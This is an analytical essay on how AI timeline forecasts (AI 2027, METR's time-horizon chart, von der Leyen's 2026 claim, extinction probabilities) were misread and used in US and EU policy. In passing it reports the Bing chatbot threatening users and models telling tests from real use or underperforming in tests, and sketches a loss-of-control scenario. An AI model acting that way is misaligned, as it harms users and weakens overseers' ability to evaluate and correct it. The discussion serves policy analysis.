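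Something like this happened to the real forecast. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI over the years. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
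|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Some of the press made the delay in the *AI 2027* forecasts look much longer than it was. If "2028" means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years in the nine months after publication. Lifland's moved by about three and a half years. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might now arrive closer to 2034, which looks like a seven-year delay when compared with the year in the title *AI 2027*. The article also called 2027 the forecasters' "central estimate" at publication, although both men's medians were later.

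The group's clarification lists similar mistakes in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*. Some of these articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, and some compared the old mode with a new median. Several also mistook the date on the group's new website for Kokotajlo's view, although the site was running the model with Lifland's assumptions.

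That website date was a third kind of statistic, which is even easier to misread. It showed what the model produces when every parameter takes its median value, which can differ a lot from the median of all the model's runs even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose researchers must clear two obstacles in sequence, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. Setting both obstacles to their median of two years gives a "median" forecast of four years. But of the nine equally likely combinations, four take four years or less and five take ten years or more, so the median of all the combinations is ten years.

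### How much was the title to blame?

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 from late 2022 until February 2025, when it moved to 2028. The title "AI 2027" therefore matched the lead author's median when the group started its first draft, but only the mode when it was published in April 2025. Alexander's launch post was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The choice is defensible, because a month-by-month story has to be set in some year and the most likely one is a natural pick. The authors also say they emphasised their uncertainty several times in the text.

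Far more people hear a title than read the text, which is why SPI-M-O's secretariat had worked hard on slide headings. The title *AI 2027* gives a date with no condition or sign of doubt. Even the British slide that became notorious for its figure of 4,000 deaths a day had a more informative title, because it included "if no changes in policy or behaviour". The AI 2027 group now concedes that it did not report its new mode or its old medians very prominently, and that people other than journalists were confused too. It has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword and changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's.

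The general public misread the forecast mostly because of the title. Reporters who wrote about the revised forecast are more to blame, since they had to look up a number and could have asked which statistic it was. White House staff have the least excuse, because they could have called the authors.

### Vance and Krishnan

Vice President JD Vance was the story's most prominent reader. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, that he was worried about AI and had read the paper by Kokotajlo, a recent guest of Douthat's. The newspaper had published the transcript of Kokotajlo's interview under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination." Douthat (2025) opens that interview, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, by asking when machines will take over. So even a reader who came to the story through a serious newspaper first encountered it as a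 forecast.

Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, an essay critical of the scenario, quotes this exchange as proof that the scenario failed. The essay argues that AI 2027 was meant to make readers take a pause seriously, but was written as a thriller about an arms race that made a pause look dangerous.

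That is a little harsh, since a vice president who says he doesn't know has not rejected the idea. Still, the essay identifies a real weakness in presenting scenarios as stories. The two endings were meant to show the benefit of slowing down, but a reader can conclude from the same plot that the United States has to win. A table of outcomes with and without a pause would have left less room for that reading.

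Vance only cited *AI 2027* in his remark. More than a year later, Axios' *First look* (2026) described the story's impact by reporting only that Vance had read it and that it had attracted a lot of attention from researchers and the media. *First look* was covering a new essay by Kokotajlo, his *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen and four others. Politicians are unlikely to mistake the new essay for a prediction, because it openly argues for spreading the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

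In November 2025, Kokotajlo gave his forecast as "around 2030". *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, by Gary Marcus, describes Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, as furious that he had been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, had called the AI 2027 scenario a work of fiction when it appeared. He now went much further than Krishnan, claiming that the United States had built its "entire national policy" on the idea of imminent AGI.

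Marcus suggests that the White House took its cues from podcasts that had promoted the story. This is possible, but he names no law, order or budget based on it. Krishnan's earlier comments also weaken the claim. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* quotes him saying three months earlier, after OpenAI launched GPT-5, that imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and "now effectively proven wrong". An adviser who had dismissed the idea in the summer was probably not basing policy on it in the autumn.

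Marcus also misreads the median, but in the opposite direction. He writes that AGI is not coming in Donald Trump's second term, and treats the new date as confirmation. That term ends in January 2029. In the invented table above, the median is 2030, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is still 35%. A later median makes an early arrival less likely but doesn't rule it out, so officials should not read "around 2030" as "not before 2030".

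The forecast dates kept changing. According to Second Thoughts, a blog on AI progress, the forecasters had estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in the story. At that speed, an event set two years after publication would happen after about three. On 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo published an update subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The group's dates had moved earlier, and they moved earlier again that November. An official who cancelled preparations because of the November 2025 post would have done so less than five months before the same forecasters began moving their dates earlier.

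### GPT-5 as evidence

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people in Washington took it as a forecast of where AI was heading. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* reports that the system for choosing which version of the model answered each question was broken, that customers ran into tight usage limits, and that many disliked the new personality. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things".

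The name GPT-5 also raised false expectations. Earlier jumps in the GPT number had meant a much larger model and a big gain in ability. GPT-5 was not significantly larger, so there was no reason to expect such a gain, but few officials would know that. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington and did not think GPT-5 was a failure, wrote that people who barely used AI had started asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". The blogger Zvi quotes him in *GPT-5* and compares the episode with January 2025, when a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek convinced many of the same people that China had caught up. In his view, Washington overreacted both to DeepSeek's model, which was presented well, and to GPT-5, which was presented badly.

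Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The full text, in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), is more qualified. He was disputing the prediction of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its competitors behind and becomes superintelligent. He observed that the leading models instead had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. He wrote that he did not mean to deny the progress, and he called the improvement strong. He also acknowledged that the situation "could change", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) noted. Fortune (2025) placed him between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who were then publicly arguing about AI's future.

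According to Transformer, the launch gave Sacks a false sense of security. That is a fair reading of his remark that predictions of job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself", but it leaves out what he wrote about progress. His real mistake was about timing, because *AI 2027* has AI improving gradually until 2027 and so predicts no take-off in August 2025.

Seeing closely matched models in August 2025 should have changed his mind very little. Suppose an official gives a 20% chance to a take-off in 2027. She thinks that closely matched models in August 2025 are 90% likely if that take-off is coming and 95% likely if it isn't. Seeing them should lower her estimate from 20% to about 19%. The same observation would be strong evidence against a prediction that the take-off would be under way by mid-2025, but the best-known forecast did not include that prediction.

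Zvi argues convincingly that GPT-5's launch did not cause Washington to focus on making American chips and models dominant worldwide, because the administration had declared that aim months earlier and had already struck its AI chip deal with the United Arab Emirates. He was responding to a *Financial Times* article in which analysts said that Washington no longer saw AGI as a risk and had switched its focus to dominance. Had they been right, this would have been the clearest case of an AI forecast, or the apparent failure of one, redirecting a government.

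In the same weeks, Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD export certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the sales. An official who thought AGI was near would presumably have wanted to keep those chips out of China, so a change of mind about AGI could have made the deal easier. But Transformer cites reports that White House technology staff had not vetted the revenue-sharing arrangement, and members of Congress from both parties attacked it on other grounds. The sceptical reading of GPT-5 looks more like a timely justification for a policy the White House already preferred than the reason for it.

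### Misreading METR's chart

GPT-5 landed almost exactly on the trend in METR's chart of time horizons, even as officials were calling it a disappointment. The same data can give both impressions, depending on which earlier model GPT-5 is compared with. On METR's long-run trend, the length of tasks that models can manage doubled every seven months. OpenAI had released its previous leading model, o3, about four months before GPT-5, so the trend implies tasks only about 1.5 times as long. Compared with GPT-4, which was 29 months older, it implies tasks nearly 18 times as long. When companies release models often, each improvement will therefore be small and look like a slowdown to somebody who expected a large one.

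Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, compared models over a longer period. He judged that the best models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but his view did not prevail in Washington that month.

Enthusiasts misread the chart too, often by treating a time horizon as the time an AI can work unattended or the share of a job it can take over. In the same week, METR's researchers reported that AI agents from early 2025 often wrote code that did the required job but needed fixing before anyone could use it, because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. They warned that the automatic scoring behind many benchmarks may overstate how well agents perform on real work.

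The chart gave an official good reason to reject the claim that progress had stopped, but much weaker reason to believe that agents could replace her staff at the pace it showed. Transformer printed METR's warning directly below its praise for the graph. A briefing that included only the graph would have led the official to overestimate what GPT-5 could do, and one that included only the headlines about its launch would have led her to underestimate it.

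### "Already next year"

The closest thing to a documented use of an AI date in a budget is a speech that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave at the EU's annual budget conference on 20 May 2025. She said that during the talks on the current budget, the Commission had not expected AI to come close to human reasoning until about 2050, but that it now expected this "already next year". Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* gives more of the passage than most reports, including her statement that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, and that the budget would therefore have to respond fast.

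She was arguing for flexibility and didn't need the date to do so. The EU sets its budget seven years at a time, and the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had already shown how much can happen in that time. Relying on the date even conflicts with her conclusion. If the expected year can move from 2050 to 2026 during a single budget, it could easily move again, so the new date deserves little confidence.

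Some of that 24-year jump may also come from relying on different forecasters. A date around 2050 resembles the median of a survey of researchers, and as of 2025 the latest AI Impacts survey still put human-level machines at 2047. "Next year" resembles the prediction that Anthropic had sent to the US government two months before the speech. Comparing an old survey of researchers with a new company statement will show a large acceleration whether or not either group has changed its mind.

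Listeners then made the claim stronger. Von der Leyen had said that AI would *approach* human reasoning, which is too vague to score. The Lifeboat Foundation's headline turned this into "human-level AI by 2026", and MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) summarised it as a claim that AI would *reach* human-level reasoning. With 2026 nearly over, supporters and critics could both cite evidence, because OpenAI's agents now complete some research tasks but fail a larger number of long tasks.

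The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the statement and received an answer about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature. It named four people: Amodei, Altman, Huang and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

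On 10 November 2025 the council published an open letter from 73 scientists. The letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), called von der Leyen's statement unscientific and said she had relied on claims by Amodei, Huang and Altman that were marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology". It did not mention Bengio. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that the signatories wanted her to retract the statement, check companies' marketing claims diligently and seek impartial evidence. The National (2025) reported that the council also accused her of helping to inflate a speculative bubble.

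The signatories were right to ask for better evidence. Three of the Commission's four named sources ran companies that gain when governments expect powerful AI soon, and a list of names does not show how anyone arrived at 2026. But leaving out the fourth source, an academic, made the Commission's case look worse than it was, and a commercial motive is a reason to check a prediction, not proof that it is false. The Commission seems to have defended the date as responsible planning rather than a firm prediction. The only account of this defence is *Ursula von der Leyen on Artificial Intelligence*, an online profile that appears to be machine-written, so it should carry little weight. If the account is accurate, von der Leyen had used the words "we expect" to introduce something close to a planning scenario.

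In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Kris Shrishak of the Irish council and the researcher Abeba Birhane argue that the date affected EU policy. They cite the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission says it expects the next generation of models to bring a leap in capabilities. The Commission published that plan in April 2025, a month before the speech, so the speech cannot have shaped it. Both may draw on the same predictions, however, and a forecast is more likely to have changed a decision in a written plan for public investment than in a speech. Proving that it did would require earlier drafts, or a record of what the Commission would have built if it had still expected to wait until 2050.

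## Should AI policy rest on probabilities and dates?

The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen wanted better evidence for a date. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, doubt that anyone can supply good evidence for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, another number policymakers often hear. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call such estimates "highly misleading". When Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reissued the essay in October, they wrote that talk of these probabilities was driving public debate and policy attention to an unprecedented degree.

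Their criticism of the numbers is mostly right, but it is less helpful for deciding what governments should do, because a government without a reliable probability estimate still has to decide how much to spend on protection.

### The case against the numbers

Most estimates of risk come from similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of other drivers in the same city, and a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable record. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

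A good theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how impact frequency varies with asteroid size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts far larger than any they have seen. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI. Some estimate the computing power AGI needs from that of the human brain, but that figure is itself very uncertain and has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

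That leaves personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risks, held in late 2022, participants gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

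Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent record can't show that a forecaster is good at judging rare events, so it doesn't justify trusting her forecasts of them without an explanation. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead under a standard scoring method.

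That figure is much too pessimistic. It assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all about events that aren't rare, so luck on those questions hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 questions would be enough to tell them apart. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, and those probabilities are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the events happens.

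But nobody can write 300 unrelated questions that resemble human extinction caused by AI, and someone who judges rare bank failures well may judge this risk badly. The argument about track records therefore depends on the argument that there is no reference class, and adds little to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's final, political argument is that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, it owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited, and a forecaster's estimate of 3% is a poor one. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, and they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. They also say nobody can forecast that risk, and a reader pointed out in a comment on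 the essay that their claim about restrictions is itself a forecast of it.

### What a government can do without a good number

Policymakers who refuse to state a probability still imply one by what they decide. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that the government would pay £1 trillion to avoid. By the cost-loss rule, the measure is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower.

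This reply shows that some number is unavoidable, but it doesn't make the published numbers any better. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an online response to the essay, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus adds that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable, because readers can see who is consistently right. That is a good reason to state probabilities for next year's test scores, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

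Wide disagreement can also be a reason to prepare. The median estimates of experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight, but both are above the 0.2% threshold, so the government in the example could buy the £1 billion measure without deciding who is right. If the measure cost £20 billion, the threshold would be 4%. Neither median reaches that, although the estimates of more than a quarter of the experts do.

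Averaging the estimates is risky because it gives the most influence to whoever names the highest number. If a government gives a 10% weight to one adviser who says 50%, that adviser alone adds five percentage points to the average. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against treating extinction as an almost unlimited loss, since any probability above zero would then justify any sacrifice. Disagreement is therefore a much better argument for cheap preparation than for stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor roughly agree, since they favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

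Another reply is that some of the forecasts leading up to the final one can be scored. Suppose a catastrophe requires AI to become far more capable than people by 2040 (60%), companies to let it run important systems with little supervision (50%), the AI to act seriously against their wishes (20%), and everyone to fail to stop it (10%). These invented figures multiply to 0.6%. Forecasters can build a record on the first two steps, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that success at predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting more of them. But the last two steps affect the result just as much. If the chance that everyone fails to stop the AI is 1% instead of 10%, the result falls to 0.06%, and a good record of predicting AI test scores can't show which figure is right.

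According to another comment on the essay, AI risk has no natural baseline, unlike the risk of an asteroid hitting the Earth, where the baseline is what happens if nobody intervenes. AI companies try to make their products controllable in order to sell them, so a p(doom) might include all future safety work or only what companies would do without new laws, and people seldom state which. This can lead to the same circularity that Kucharski saw in epidemic models, because a minister might see a low figure that assumes a new law and conclude that no law is needed.

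People could agree about all these weaknesses and still disagree about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict developers. Someone who puts it on anyone who exposes the public to a new danger can look at the same table and ask why developers should be allowed to proceed. People also disagree on a factual question, whether experience with today's AI reveals much about losing control of far more capable systems. If it does, estimates should converge as evidence comes in. Few participants changed their minds during the 2022 tournament, but there was much less evidence to learn from then.

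### Waiting for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Kapoor helped write the report and Narayanan was a senior adviser, though it doesn't necessarily represent any contributor's views and makes no policy recommendations.

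The dilemma is unusually sharp for AI because capabilities change from month to month, while a major law can take years. Companies also keep much of the evidence to themselves. Even with good access, a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release, because it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. The dilemma often requires acting despite doubt, as several companies did in 2025 when they added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

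Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments can't count on evidence arriving if they wait. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes, so outside researchers learned less than they could have. A government that demands strong evidence before it requires disclosure may therefore never get it. Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for more proof with those of the tobacco industry's defenders in 1965 and an opponent of climate action in 1990.

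They chose precedents in which delay proved harmful. The 1976 swine flu case is a counterexample, because Russell Alexander was right to ask what evidence would justify waiting, and his question went unanswered. Historical cases can show that people sometimes demand proof as a delaying tactic, but not whether they are doing so now.

Their argument is stronger where it separates rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. They concede that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but argue that it is a reason to adopt the second kind sooner, such as a duty to register large models or report serious incidents. They list 15 measures of the second kind, including outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and documented shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union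 had fully adopted nine and Britain one.

This comes close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say they want, since a government can justify requiring incident reports without claiming that extinction is likely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also states that more reporting by leading developers would greatly help research. Casper and colleagues go too far, though, when they call the downside of registering AI systems "practically negligible", because 15 sets of paperwork may be a much greater burden for a start-up than for Google.

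### RAND's principles

Sarma and colleagues take up that objection in their RAND review. They describe the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. They warn that, taken to extremes, this argument could justify almost any spending, because every safety measure looks cheap compared with a catastrophe. The harms of excessive caution are harder to see, since nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted.

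They propose sorting policies by how much they depend on a date:

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety rules | When tests show a dangerous ability, before the model is on sale. Plan for the shorter plausible timelines. |
| Support for research, computing and training | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |
| Help for displaced workers | When job losses or falling wages appear, but with benefit and retraining systems built years ahead |

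Expert staff and the ability to test AI systems come first, because they are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, much as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to estimate how different policies would change the outcome, as epidemic modelers do in their scenarios.

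This advice is sensible, but the second row is less neutral than it looks. Continuous support for AI research is a good policy in every future only if faster progress is good in every future, which people who fear losing control of AI deny. Sarma and colleagues also take American leadership in AI as a goal. A government can legitimately hold that goal, but it doesn't follow from uncertainty about dates.

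RAND recommends concrete triggers, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks, but only as a signal to reassess plans. It warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because AI has already passed many once-remarkable thresholds, such as professional exams, without any dramatic change in policy. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, instead wants stricter controls that take effect automatically. AI's record on exams supports RAND's point that it is hard to choose a meaningful threshold in advance. But policymakers can easily keep a promise to reassess without changing anything, as the American officials did when they reviewed the swine flu programme in the summer of 1976 and carried on.

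### Do capability triggers avoid forecasting?

Many AI companies have adopted triggers of their own, known as if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that many of these frameworks are built on such commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use biological weapons, the developer will add stronger security and monitor how people use the model. This rule contains no date, so it seems to avoid the argument about when AGI will arrive.

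A rule triggered by capability still assumes a pace of progress, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a rule applies once a model's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, reaches 40 hours, and the safeguards take six months to prepare. The developer must start preparing them at a shorter horizon, and how much shorter depends on how fast horizons double. The last column shows what happens if the developer assumes that horizons double every seven months and therefore sets its alert at 22 hours.

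| Actual doubling time | Horizon at which work must start | Warning from an alert at 22 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 hours | 2.5 months |
| 4 months | 14 hours | 3.4 months |
| 7 months | 22 hours | 6 months |

Recent estimates include all three doubling times, and under two of them the safeguards would be unfinished when the rule took effect. Legislatures have a much harder problem. If a law takes two years to pass and horizons double every four months, Parliament would have to start work on it when models could manage only tasks of under 40 minutes, and few members would see the urgency at that point.

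The alert will also come late if a model does worse in tests than in real use. A company that acts when it "cannot rule out" a danger is still using a probability threshold, though an unstated one. Two companies with identical test results could reasonably decide differently because one requires more certainty.

Some governments use a model's training computation as the trigger for regulation because it is easy to measure. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, so a dangerous model might stay below the training limit. Casper and colleagues accept that computation is a rough guide to danger, but defend it for duties such as registration, where a mistake mostly means unnecessary paperwork. That seems right, though the same mistake would matter far more if the limit decided which models a company could sell.

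Reporting duties depend least on how fast AI progresses, but even they need a timetable. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

These policies still require a forecast of how fast a measured ability will grow over the next several months, whereas an extinction policy would require the probability of something that has never happened. Forecasters can be scored on ability growth within a year, and a regulator who finds that an alert came late can lower the threshold that triggers it.

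### Who gains from a forecast?

AI companies benefit when investors expect powerful AI soon, and they can use the same expectation to argue against regulation. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), OpenAI has argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances in a race with China. Companies can also benefit from doubt. A company might tell investors that its models will soon transform the economy while telling legislators that nobody has shown the models to be dangerous.

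Campaigners and forecasters have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety, and that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. They also think scoring rules push estimates upwards, because under some rules a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens can never repair their score. This last complaint is weaker, because a person who can't decide between a 0.01% chance and a 2% chance should report about 1% anyway. That is the figure to use in a cost-loss calculation, even though it is half her higher estimate and 100 times her lower one.

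The critics also have stakes in the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*, and their reputations would suffer somewhat if the alarming forecasts came true. But Narayanan also advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable, so it would be unfair to call him an opponent of forecasting. Casper and colleagues found that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list company ties held by five of its 17 authors. Narayanan was one of the 17 but not one of the five. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

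Because there are interests on every side, an official can't correct for them by moving every date a few years later or halving every probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the companies whose future they predict, and that outsiders test the influential models. Until then, officials could at least ask a company whether it gives investors and regulators the same forecast.

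### Do forecasts of AGI start a race?

Even an honest forecast might do harm if governments respond by hurrying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the prospect of AGI could set off intense competition between the United States and China, because some people believe the first country to build it could dominate the world. Each side might then cut back on safety to build AGI first.

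The expected date matters because precautions use up a larger share of the remaining time when that date is near. Six months of extra testing takes a twentieth of the time available if a company expects its rival to build AGI in ten years, but half if it expects the rival to do so in one.

There is documentary evidence that some officials think this way. *Against racing to AGI* cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. The paper nonetheless expresses doubt that a race to AGI had begun by 2025. The commission's recommendation does not show that Congress spent more or that any company tested less.

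Sarma and colleagues use Moore's Law as an example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chipmakers came to treat this as a schedule they had to meet or fall behind, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It is a good precedent for a forecast that speeds up an industry. But Moore's Law gave chipmakers a target for every year, while AGI forecasts differ by decades, so companies would find it much harder to organise their work around them. Sarma and colleagues do not measure the effect of forecasts on AI development, and they note that shared timelines could also help governments and researchers coordinate safety work.

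A good test would compare how long companies spent on safety testing before and after a rival's expected date moved closer. It would have to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the news that prompted it, since a powerful new Chinese model would alarm American companies even if nobody published a date.

Countries can race to develop AI without believing that AGI is near. In 2025, the White House pursued dominance in AI even while its advisers dismissed predictions of imminent AGI. An expectation that AGI will arrive soon could still make a race faster or more careless.
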